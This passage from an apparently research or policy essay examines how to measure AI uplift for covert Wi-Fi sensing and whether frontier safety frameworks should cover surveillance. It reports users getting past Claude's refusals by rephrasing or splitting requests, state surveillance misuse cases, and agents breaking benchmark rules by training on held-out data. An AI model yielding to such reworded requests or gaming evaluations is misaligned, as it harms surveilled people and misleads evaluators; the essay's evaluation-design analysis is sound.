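Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the multiplier for leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. This matters for judging RuView because, at that rate, the multiplier would grow about sixfold in eight months, roughly the time between the first criticism of RuView and the publication of *TasteVal*. The quality of the models' final results doubled only every 14.6 months, a gain of about one and a half times over the same period. Newer agents should therefore need far fewer experiments to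 reach a given result, but the best result they can reach has improved less.

The *TasteVal* tasks involved text and images, and each came with data and a scoring program. Someone building a covert sensing system starts with neither. An agent might choose a good neural network and train it efficiently, but someone still has to record radio signals from people whose positions or activities are known. Jaffe and Sherburn say they chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to verify, but sensing a stranger's home has neither property.

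*TasteVal* also includes a finding relevant to RuView's inflated scores. An automated auditor looked for results that models had obtained by breaking the rules, and it flagged none of the leading models' final submissions. Of the submissions that did break the rules, a third involved training on data reserved for checking the model. Wi-Fi researchers have often made a related mistake by using data from the same people for both training and testing. An agent working for a beginner could do the same, and the beginner would probably welcome the high score.

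Neither METR's pilot nor *TasteVal* involved radio sensing. Their results make it likely that current agents could help with the machine-learning part of the work, but can't establish whether a beginner with an agent would end up with a working sensor. Testing that would require a controlled comparison of people building the same system with and without AI.

### Combining a sensor with other information

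A crude sensor can become more revealing when someone combines its output with other facts. In the earlier example of a home that is empty 30% of the time, a verdict of "empty" from LeakyBeam was right 71% of the time, which is odds of about 2.4 to 1. A second sign changes those odds:

new odds = old odds × R

R is how many times more likely the sign is to appear when the home is empty than when it is occupied. A sign with an R of 3 would raise the probability that the home is empty from 71% to 88%.

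This holds only if the sign and LeakyBeam's result are independent. Someone asleep on the sofa is hard for LeakyBeam to detect and also leaves the house dark and quiet, so the two would often be wrong together. An analyst who treated them as independent would be too confident.

Neither the calculation nor much of the analysis of movement records needs AI. A short program could use a week of notifications from a home motion sensor to work out when the household usually goes to bed. RuView already advertises labels such as "someone sleeping" and "bathroom occupied", which it infers from sensor readings.

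A language model would be more useful for non-numerical information, such as messages, calendars and social media posts. It could also do for thousands of homes what a person could do for a few. That would matter most to an organisation that already holds the records, such as an internet provider or a police force with a court order. But a motion sensor can't tell one resident from another, and a model asked to explain the sensor's readings might use the calendar to attribute a movement to the wrong person. *Wi-Chat* and *WirelessSenseLLM* gave their models only sensor data and instructions for reading it, so they don't show how often this mistake would happen.

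## How can AI uplift for sensing be measured?

To find out whether AI helps people build sensing systems, researchers would have to randomly assign people to work with or without it, then test each person's system on real signals in an unfamiliar room. Cheaper tests exist, but in biology some greatly overestimated how much AI would help. Trials with people are slow and expensive, though, and small ones leave much uncertain. In computer security, new models made one trial's results outdated within months.

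### Knowledge questions and agent tasks

The cheapest test is a set of knowledge questions, such as why a motionless person is hard to detect or what is wrong with a published test of a sensing system. Evaluators can run it on every new model the day it is released. A model that gets most answers wrong is unlikely to help a beginner. A high score is weaker evidence that the model would help, because the beginner still has to ask the right questions, recognise mistakes and do the practical work.

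In two biology studies, AI helped novices far more with problems on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems on screen. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a laboratory over eight weeks. Among those with AI, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. Both studies used leading models from mid-2025, so better models in one study don't explain the difference.

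An automated agent task is closer to real work because the model has to do the job instead of describing it. For sensing, evaluators could give an agent recordings from several rooms and ask it to write a program that detects whether anyone is present. To guard against data leakage, they would then score the program on recordings from other rooms, which the agent could never access.

This would test the analysis of the recordings but not their collection, which a person has to do. It would also be too easy if the evaluators supplied only clean data. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 tasks that uses raw experimental data, because tests built on figures chosen for publication may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. A sensing benchmark should likewise include some failed recordings, to test whether the agent notices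 them.

### Expert review

Radio engineers could judge whether a plan that a beginner made with AI would work, and catch errors the beginner missed, before anyone built anything. But they couldn't tell whether the beginner would carry out the plan correctly. Red-teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful output from a model, has a similar gap. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that these exercises usually end when the harmful content appears, so they don't show whether a person could have used it.

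Experts can also be wrong about how much AI will help. Before the laboratory trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 47 biosecurity and virology experts and 30 superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, to forecast the outcome. Hong and colleagues report the forecast alongside the success rates they had assumed when planning the trial:

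| Share completing the main sequence | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in planning | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters overestimated both what novices could do unaided and what AI would add. Sensing experts might make the same mistakes, since an engineer who has built many such systems may have forgotten which steps beginners fail at. Expert review is better for choosing what to test, such as which tasks resemble real misuse, than for estimating how much AI helps.

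### The uplift ratio

Trials with people measure uplift directly. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a standard design with three conditions: people working alone with ordinary tools such as a search engine, AI working alone, and people working with AI. They define the uplift ratio as:

U = HAI / H

Here HAI is the performance of people with AI, and H is the performance of people without it. A second ratio compares people using AI with the better of the two working separately:

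S = HAI / max(H, AI)

Suppose 20% of people succeed alone, 45% succeed with AI, and the AI succeeds in 50% of attempts by itself. U is 2.25, so the AI helps, but S is 0.9, so people would do slightly better to leave the work to the AI. This happened in the on-screen biology study, where models alone often outscored the novices using them. Without an AI-only condition, the trial would not have shown how much the models could do with more skilled users.

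The ratio is easy to compare across tasks, but it can mislead when success is very rare or fairly common. U is 5 when the success rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, and also when it rises from 20% to 100%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning trials to detect effects large enough to raise safety concerns, such as a U of at least 5. If more than 20% of people succeed unaided, U stays below 5 even if everyone succeeds with AI. Trials should therefore report the ratio, both success rates, and the difference between them.

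If nobody succeeds without AI, U is infinite, and the framework treats this as a sign that AI has given people an ability they lacked. In a small trial, the lack of unaided successes could also be due to chance. If 10% of people can do the task unaided, there is still a 12% chance that nobody in a group of 20 will succeed.

### What the biology and cyber trials found

So few people in the laboratory trial finished that its main result, which seems to show that AI didn't help, is weak evidence either way. Hong and colleagues report that, with success rates that low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

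Measures of partial progress were more informative. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI of mid-2025 therefore probably helped novices in the laboratory a little, but not enormously.

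The trial also showed why evaluators should record where people fail. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but only 29 had used a workable combination and method in their final attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. Many of the others had failed before they needed hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't easily teach, and the models had often given them wrong advice. The 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues checked no longer made several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could find a larger gain.

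In computer security, the results went out of date even sooner. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial for the UK's AI Security Institute in which half of the 157 participants had AI. AI raised novices' completion rate on the easiest exercise by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for people with more technical skill, but the gains in completing whole exercises were generally not statistically significant. Hardly anyone finished the harder exercises, with or without AI.

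Four weeks after that report appeared, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) retested the same exercises. AI agents available in April 2026 solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The earlier trial had correctly measured what people could do with the chatbots of 2025, but by the time it was published it was a poor guide to what was possible. In the retest, the researchers ran the agents themselves and didn't test novices. Their conclusion that novices could now do the same is still plausible, because the instructions they gave the agents contained no real security knowledge.

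The results of sensing trials would probably go out of date more slowly in one respect, because an AI agent can't walk into a room and record signals. But the analysis could change as quickly as it did in computer security.

### Keeping up with new models

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to an essay by one of the people who ran it (METR, 2026). Four new leading models came out during the trial. The essay suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers can run on every model released in between.

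Vaccaro and colleagues go further and suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight that researchers estimate from past trials. A new model would then need a full trial only if its predicted uplift were high enough to cause concern. The idea is sensible, but estimating several weights takes many trials of the same kind. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of AI on harmful tasks. Four gave no sample size, and most concerned biological or chemical weapons. None concerned sensing, so researchers don't yet have trials from which to estimate the weights for it.

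### Who takes part, and what they can use without AI

Researchers designing a sensing trial have to specify whose abilities it measures. People who want to spy on a partner or neighbour won't volunteer for a study, so researchers would have to recruit stand-ins, such as adults who are comfortable with computers but have no training in radio or machine learning. In interviews for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 16 people who had run similar trials described recruitment as a central problem. Stand-ins also lack an attacker's motives and may give up where a determined person would carry on.

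Skill with AI also matters. In the laboratory trial, everyone had four hours of training in using AI before random assignment, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the models to examine. A sensing trial could include one group of people who rarely use AI and another of people who use coding agents every week. That would help distinguish what most people can do now from what they might do with more practice.

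The choice of baseline can change the answer completely. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), advises judging increases in risk against an appropriate base case. For sensing there are at least three reasonable ones:

| What people have without AI | What the trial then measures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary internet search | Whether AI helps a beginner who starts with nothing |
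| Search and published code | Whether AI adds to what researchers have already shared |
| Search, published code and a budget for commercial products | Whether AI adds anything that money can't already buy |

Measured against the third baseline, AI would probably add nothing to detecting movement in one's own home, because anyone can buy a motion sensor. It could add a lot to recognising a particular person by radio, because shops sell much less that helps with that task. A result reported without its baseline therefore means almost nothing.

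Keeping AI away from the comparison group has become harder because search engines now show AI-written answers. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on the laptops they supplied and on the laboratory's network, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only group still said they had sometimes used it. Some of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommend an amnesty after the trial, so that participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay.

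Skilled people may refuse to join a trial that could require them to work without AI. METR (2026), in an update on its study of software developers, reports that more developers were declining to join for this reason. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed the people and tasks that AI helps most, which makes the measured gain too small. A sensing trial that recruited programmers would face the same problem. Comparing an old model with a new one, as METR did in its later pilot, avoids the problem but measures only the improvement between the two models.

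### A harmless test with real signals

Researchers can't ask people to spy on strangers, but as a harmless substitute they could ask participants to detect consenting volunteers in a room that belongs to the testers. Participants would build and adjust their systems in one room. Staff would then set up each system in a second room, where both the room and the volunteers would be new to the participant.

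The final test could consist of 20 short periods. Before each one, staff would toss a coin to decide whether a volunteer should be in the room, and keep the result secret. The system would then report "occupied" or "empty". Some volunteers should keep still, because people who move are much easier to detect. If passing required at least 15 correct answers, a system that guessed at random or always gave the same answer would have about a 2% chance of passing. An impressive display like RuView's would not affect the score.

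As in the laboratory trial, the researchers should also record how far each person got. Someone might collect usable recordings but fail to analyse them, or build a detector that worked only in the first room. If nobody passed the final test, this record could still show whether AI had helped.

Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence that a stand-in predicts performance on the task it represents. They suggest requiring an R² above 0.25 on similar tasks, where R² is the share of the variation in one result that the other accounts for. This is a low threshold, since up to three quarters of the variation can remain unexplained. In an appendix, they ask only for a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.06.

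Trials can match the real task more closely in sensing than in biology. Making a harmless protein is a different job from making a weapon, but a radio signal changes in the same way whether or not the person in the room has agreed to be there. Researchers could also test harder tasks, such as recognising someone, with consenting volunteers. They still couldn't reproduce everything about covert use. A spy may have no labelled recordings from the target's home and no way to check whether the system works there, so success in a trial could overstate what the same person could do in secret. A trial could also understate it, because a spy might spend months on the job instead of a few days.

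A harmless task may also hide the effect of a model's safeguards. A model might help with detecting volunteers but refuse to explain how to watch a neighbour. A trial with the harmless task would then measure what the model could contribute without safeguards, and researchers would have to test separately how often it refused. In the cyber trial, half the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more further attempts.

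### 4 out of 20 against 9 out of 20

Suppose researchers run this trial with 40 people. Of the 20 without AI, 4 build a system that passes the final test. Of the 20 with AI, 9 do. The gain is 45% minus 20%, or 25 percentage points, and the uplift ratio is 2.25. Those figures sound large, but a few lucky or unusually able people could have produced much of the difference. The standard error measures how much the gain would vary by chance from one trial to another:

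standard error = √(0.45 × 0.55 / 20 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 20) ≈ 0.143

A rough 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate:

0.25 ± 1.96 × 0.143 ≈ −0.03 to 0.53

The true gain could plausibly be anything from −3 to 53 percentage points, so AI might slightly hinder people or might let more than half of them do something they couldn't do before. Some benefit is more likely than not, but its size remains very uncertain after this trial.

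A result of no difference would also settle little. If 4 people passed in each group, the estimated gain would be zero, but the interval would run from about −25 to 25 points. A developer could truthfully report "no significant uplift" even if AI had doubled the success rate. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend an equivalence test. Before the trial, the researchers name the largest gain they would consider harmless, and they may claim that AI adds little only if the data rule out anything bigger.

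Larger groups make the estimate more precise, but only slowly. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting an effect large enough to matter, because missing a dangerous gain is worse than raising a false alarm. For a 95% chance of detecting a true rise from 20% to 45%, the trial would need about 85 people in each group. If the success rates stayed the same, the interval would then narrow to a range from about 11 to 39 points.

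That is roughly the size of the biology and cyber trials. A sensing trial should cost less than the biology one, since it needs no secure laboratory and might last days instead of weeks. But more realistic trials usually have fewer participants. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested people and agents on an organisation's live network, which is more realistic than an exercise, but had too few participants for reliable statistical tests.

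### Separating the sensing model from the assistant

Participants in this trial could get help from two kinds of AI, a specialised sensing model and a general assistant. If one group gets both and the other gets neither, nobody can tell which of them made the difference.

Researchers can measure much of the sensing model's contribution without recruiting anyone to build a system, by running the model and the best conventional method on the same recordings and comparing their answers. Suppose the two agree on 170 of 200 recordings. Of the other 30, the model is right on 21 and the conventional method on 9, so the model's accuracy is 6 percentage points higher. Recordings from the same room resemble each other, so 200 recordings from 20 rooms would be much better evidence than 200 from two.

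This doesn't show whether a beginner could get the model working. A trial with four groups would, because it tests each kind of AI separately and then both together. The success rates below are invented:

| | Without an assistant | With an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software | 20% | 25% |
| Specialised sensing model | 30% | 60% |

The assistant adds 5 points for people with conventional software and 30 points for people with the sensing model. The difference between those gains is called the interaction:

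interaction = (60 − 30) − (25 − 20) = 25 percentage points

In this example, each kind of AI adds little by itself, and most of the danger comes from combining them. A developer who tested only the assistant would report a gain of 5 points and miss the effect of the combination. Measuring that interaction takes a large trial, however. With 20 people in each group, the 95% interval around it would extend about 39 points in either direction. Estimating it as precisely as a simple difference between two groups would require about four times as many people in total.

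### Photographs and anonymous writers

Researchers have already measured what AI can do in two kinds of surveillance that need no sensing equipment. One is working out where a photograph was taken. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 AI models on this task in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*. The models did poorly on ordinary street views but reached 61% accuracy on pictures like those posted on social media. *GeoShield* (2025) cites another study in which OpenAI's o3 identified the right street for 60% of photographs.

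These scores are for AI alone. To calculate uplift, researchers would also need to know how often a person with a search engine and a map could locate the same photographs, and how much better that person did with AI. The large difference between street views and social media pictures is still a useful warning for sensing, because an average over both would have hidden the result that matters most to someone who is being stalked.

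*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) compares language models with a baseline of older automated methods. Deanonymisation means working out who is behind an anonymous or pseudonymous account, or which accounts belong to the same person. The study found that language models did this at scale, outperformed the older methods, and often succeeded where those methods had no suitable data. It concludes that writing under a lasting pseudonym no longer gives meaningful protection. Because the baseline didn't include a patient human investigator, the result is better evidence of how many people someone could unmask than of whether a determined person could already have unmasked one.

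Both kinds of test are much easier to run than a sensing trial, which needs a room and volunteers. The researchers know the right answers, the data is already digital, and a model can attempt thousands of cases in a day. Developers can therefore measure some surveillance abilities routinely and cheaply.

### Publishing the results safely

A trial that found a large gain would be useful to the public and possibly to spies. Readers need to know who took part, what the comparison group could use, how the researchers defined success, how many people succeeded and how uncertain the result is. Those details don't help anyone build a sensor, but the working systems, the code and the transcripts of the most successful participants might.

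Withholding too much makes trials harder for others to interpret and check. Paskov and colleagues interviewed the people running 16 trials, three of which were never expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee complained that developers' summaries often leave out how long participants had, such as a day or a week. Rodriguez and colleagues could correct the explanation of the laboratory trial only because they had access to its transcripts. It is probably best to publish the design and results in full and let vetted researchers examine the rest.

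The recordings for BFId, a system that recognises people by how their walk affects Wi-Fi signals, are an example of restricted release. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) offers them on request for non-commercial research, according to its request page, *BFId Dataset*. KIT's *BFId Dataset Release Agreement* requires every user to sign and wait for approval. Users may use the data only for academic research and may not pass it on, even to another department of their own university. Students, and postdoctoral researchers without a permanent contract, also need the signature of a permanent member of staff, who then shares responsibility.

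These rules make casual misuse less likely and leave a record of who has the data. But they depend on people keeping their word, since KIT can't see what happens to a copy once it has left. The agreement also doesn't ban attempts to identify the 197 participants, require secure storage of the recordings or set a date for deleting them. It doesn't mention neural networks trained on the data either, and these could be more useful to a spy than the recordings. An agreement for a sensing trial should cover all four points, and the researchers should settle its terms before they recruit anyone, so that volunteers know what they are consenting to.

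## Should dangerous-capability evaluations cover surveillance?

The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't call for a radio-sensing trial, which would need about 170 people to give a reasonably clear answer. Dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI system could cause serious harm or help someone else do so, concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Developers deal with surveillance mainly through usage policies, but state-linked groups have still used chatbots to build phone-interception software and compile files on dissidents. None of the surveillance cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) involves radio sensing. For radio sensing, cheap tests on each new model seem better than a full trial. The argument for a formal threshold is stronger for AI that sifts messages, posts and phone records in bulk.

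### What the frameworks cover

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has committed to add safeguards or withhold a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. At that level, the framework calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

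Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) work similarly. Developers can follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code names four risks that they must assess, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the code's requirements, covers the same four.

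| Framework | What it covers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| EU code, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control |

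None of these lists includes surveillance. Nor does OpenAI's second list, of risks that it studies but doesn't yet track formally. The EU code leaves the most room for surveillance, because it also has developers look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Privacy is a fundamental right in EU law, so a developer could assess surveillance under the code, but it isn't on the code's list of risks that every developer must assess.

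Government testing institutes have similar priorities. When the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse as priorities. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation began work that June with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These institutes don't publish everything they test, so they may pay more attention to surveillance than their stated priorities suggest.

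### How people have misused chatbots for surveillance

Unlike a capability threshold, which depends on what a model can do, a usage policy restricts what customers do with it. Anthropic's usage policy forbids surveillance and profiling without consent, including building files on activists, journalists and dissidents. The company trains its model, Claude, to refuse such requests and closes the accounts of people who break the rules.

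The largest case Anthropic describes is in Mali. One customer, probably an independent consultant working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. The platform can recognise a speaker's voice across SIM cards, infer secret meetings and generate an intelligence file on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, and the customer designed the platform to get around that requirement.

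Several other cases involved analysis more than engineering. An Iranian unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts. A Chinese police academy student obtained guidance listing ten private citizens as targets for "control", which could mean intercepting their petitions, summoning them for coercive interviews or monitoring their movements. Someone aligned with the Chinese government, who spoke no Arabic, used Claude to write to potential informants in Syria in the local dialect and translate their replies as they arrived.

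Claude's refusals were inconsistent. It refused the student's first request but complied when the student rephrased it. It refused explicit requests from the Iranian units to profile people but helped with much of the software they used to do so. Claude also refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from another Iranian user, but the user had more success after splitting the work into small, innocent-looking pieces.

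OpenAI has reported similar activity, mostly at the planning stage. It banned one user who had asked ChatGPT for promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe", and another who wanted help with a proposal for a system to warn of Uyghur arrivals. The first user didn't run the monitoring on OpenAI's model. The accounts in OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) wrote sales pitches and corrected code for monitoring tools that ran on other companies' models. Those in its *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) sought help designing such systems. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) lists AI-assisted surveillance, censorship and control among the threats the company wants to expose.

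These reports show that such misuse happens, but not how common it is, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and could describe only those it had caught. The reports also don't measure uplift directly. Anthropic judges it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, without a comparison group. Without AI, the Malian consultant might have hired programmers at greater cost, or the intelligence service might have bought a finished system from a commercial supplier.

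### The case for a threshold

Raman and colleagues make the broadest argument for widening the frameworks. They define intolerable risks to include severe harm to human rights, and they want thresholds to cover harm that builds up gradually as well as single catastrophes. An early draft of their paper covered only misuse of dangerous capabilities. After workshops with people from industry, government and civil society, they added broader harms such as discrimination and economic disruption. They don't propose a threshold for surveillance, which isn't among their eight categories, but their argument could be extended to support one.

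Such a threshold could resemble the one OpenAI uses for biological weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021 did. A model might reach a similar level for surveillance if it lets one person with basic technical skills secretly identify or track people whom that person otherwise could not.

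OpenAI's five criteria for the risks it tracks are a useful test of whether dangerous-capability evaluations should cover surveillance. The table applies them to two uses of AI that might fall under a surveillance threshold.

| Criterion | A stalker senses people by radio | A state analyses a population's data |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: AI could lead to severe harm | Yes, for the victim | Yes |
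| Measurable: tests can track the danger | Yes, with consenting volunteers | Partly |
| Severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No, for any one stalker | Possibly, over time |
| Net new: not achievable at that scale or cost with 2021 tools | Unknown | Possibly, because of the cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: immediate harm, or no feasible way to prevent it | Usually not | Uncertain |

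Radio sensing clearly fails the test of severity, at least when one person does it to another. Population-scale surveillance could meet it, depending on how one adds up the harm. A simple estimate is:

added harm = N × p × a

- N is the number of people under surveillance.
- p is the chance that surveillance leads to death or grave injury for any one of them.
- a is the share of those cases that would not have happened without AI.

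Suppose a system covers 20 million people and leads to grave injury for one in 10,000 of them. Those 2,000 injuries would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If a state would have built the same system without AI in four cases out of five, AI adds only a fifth of that harm, or 400 injuries. These rates are invented, but they show why it matters how much a state could do without AI. The estimate leaves out people who are never arrested but stop speaking freely because they think someone is watching.

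The same reasoning applies to stalkers. Each watches only a few people, but the chance of serious harm to each victim is much higher, and a widely available model could help thousands of stalkers at once. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives an example of severe harm: a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A thousand separate stalking cases would not fit that example, even if they caused more harm in total.

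Supporters of a surveillance threshold can also point to Google's threshold for harmful manipulation. Like surveillance, manipulation is hard to measure, and its harm is spread across many people. If Google can define a dangerous level of manipulation, a developer could presumably define one for surveillance.

A threshold for bulk profiling could come too late, however, because models already on sale might exceed it. The surveillance operations that Anthropic describes used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its more capable Fable and Mythos classes. If current models do exceed the threshold, testing would only confirm that developers need better safeguards now. Thresholds are more useful for abilities that models don't yet have, which may include helping a beginner build a working through-wall sensor.

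### The case for law and usage rules

OpenAI and Anthropic in effect reserve their thresholds for larger catastrophes and leave surveillance to other rules. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. To keep its scaling policy focused, it leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

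In 2025, for example, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it didn't meet the definition of severe harm and because OpenAI thought many of the problems needed solutions across society. The company now relies on rules against political manipulation and on investigations of misuse. It later included manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, but argues there that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand.

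The main argument for this approach is that surveillance uses ordinary skills. A model that can find patterns in phone records can also help a network engineer locate a fault, and one that can detect breathing in a radio signal can help a family look after an elderly relative. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) write in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineers assess a system in the setting where people will use it. A humanoid robot poses different dangers in a care home and in a factory, so it needs different controls. The paper doesn't discuss surveillance, but its argument fits well, because consent often makes the difference between care and spying, and a test of the model alone can't show whether the person being monitored has agreed.

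A surveillance threshold could also lead developers to block help with radio signals, which would obstruct medical monitoring and the security research that exposed LeakyBeam and BFId. Full trials would take money and staff away from testing whether AI helps with biological weapons, where a missed danger could kill far more people.

Usage rules also have serious weaknesses. Governments write the laws and can ignore them, as the Malian case shows, and private surveillance falls into the legal gaps described earlier. A ban can also come after the work is finished. The Malian platform runs on the state's own computers with locally installed AI models, so closing the consultant's account stopped further development but didn't shut the platform down. Banned users can move to another company's model, and OpenAI notes that some groups already use several models at different stages of an operation.

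A threshold wouldn't solve these problems either. It binds only the developers who adopt it, and a safeguard on one model achieves little if an unrestricted model can do the same job. When Google decides whether to release a model that has crossed one of its misuse thresholds, it counts the added risk as probably low if similarly capable public models have few safeguards. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the combined risk can grow without anyone being responsible for it.

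### Cameras, phones and Wi-Fi

How much radio sensing matters also depends on what else a spy could use:

| Means | What it can reveal | What the watcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Who is in view and what they are doing | A line of sight, or access to someone else's camera |
| Phone records | Where a phone has been and whom its owner contacts | Access to the phone, an app or the network |
| Wi-Fi feedback | Whether someone is present; who it is, if the watcher has labelled recordings | A place within range of the network |

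Most of the spies that Anthropic describes used social media, and the Malian platform used phone networks. A Russian espionage group exploited flaws in camera-streaming services to access its victims' live cameras. These cases fit BFId researcher Julian Todt's earlier remark that spies have simpler tools than Wi-Fi.

But wireless networks have an advantage over visible cameras because, as he told Dumé, they are "invisible and raise no suspicion". Wi-Fi sensing also works on people who have left their phones at home, and Thorsten Strufe, another of the researchers, warns that authoritarian states could use it to track demonstrators. However, a state that has cameras along the route of a march has little need for Wi-Fi sensing.

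Wi-Fi has the clearest advantage over hidden cameras inside a home that the watcher can't enter. To use a camera there, the watcher would have to get one installed or hack one that is already there. LeakyBeam requires neither, and it works without a neural network. The covert use that suits Wi-Fi best therefore depends little on AI, and better access rules for chatbots would do little to prevent it. Recognising a particular person through a wall would depend much more on AI, but nobody has shown that it works in a stranger's home.

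### States and stalkers

In radio sensing, AI probably helps stalkers more than it helps states, because states can already buy equipment and hire experts.

The argument fails for work that needs many staff. Anthropic describes a Chinese unit monitoring religious groups that once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office producing thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Even a rich state has a limited number of analysts who can read Persian posts or hold a conversation in Syrian Arabic. AI eases that limit and leaves fewer people who might object to the work or report it to a journalist.

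AI could also make home motion records more useful to states by reducing the staff needed to combine them with messages and other text from thousands of households.

Less evidence has been published about stalkers. Nearly all the surveillance operators in Anthropic's report were linked to states, but stalkers who use chatbots may be harder to detect. A state unit that sends thousands of similar requests leaves a pattern that investigators can find, while a jealous partner who asks a few questions about a home motion sensor looks like any other customer. Monitoring after release is therefore least likely to catch the people whom radio sensing might help most, which is a good reason to measure what a model could do for them before it is released.

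### Specialised sensing models

Even if developers added surveillance to their frameworks, they would not cover most models that analyze radio signals, because the frameworks are for large general-purpose models. A university team trained BFId's network, for example, for a single task.

The difference in size is enormous. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating this is:

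training operations ≈ 6 × adjustable parameters × pieces of data processed

The largest Wi-Fi model that Jiang and colleagues trained has 86 million parameters, and they had about 1.3 million signal samples. If each sample counts as 1,000 pieces of data and the model went through them all 100 times, training took about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations. The 1,000 and the 100 are assumptions, but their product would have to be more than 100,000 times larger for the model to reach the limit. Raman and colleagues warn more generally that a narrow focus on advanced capabilities can miss harm from smaller, specialised tools.

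Lowering the limit to include such models would be impractical because it would also cover many medical, industrial and scientific models. The rules on biometric identification are a better fit because they apply to what a system does, whatever its size. Universities can also restrict access to trained networks, as KIT does with the BFId recordings.

Developers of general-purpose models could still test how much their assistants help people use specialised models. Google already aims to assess the systems that people are likely to build with its models, as well as the models themselves. For sensing, a developer could give an agent a published sensing network and a set of recordings, then measure whether the agent can get the network to work in an unfamiliar room.

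### Cheap indicators

A third option is to track surveillance capabilities with inexpensive tests and run a full trial only when the results change. Google and OpenAI already do this for other risks. Google uses early-warning evaluations to estimate how close a model is to a threshold. Each threshold has a lower alert level, and a model that reaches the alert level gets a closer assessment. In 2026 Google added lower thresholds for significant risks that fall short of its most severe category, and it may extend them to more kinds of risk. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and can follow them with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies.

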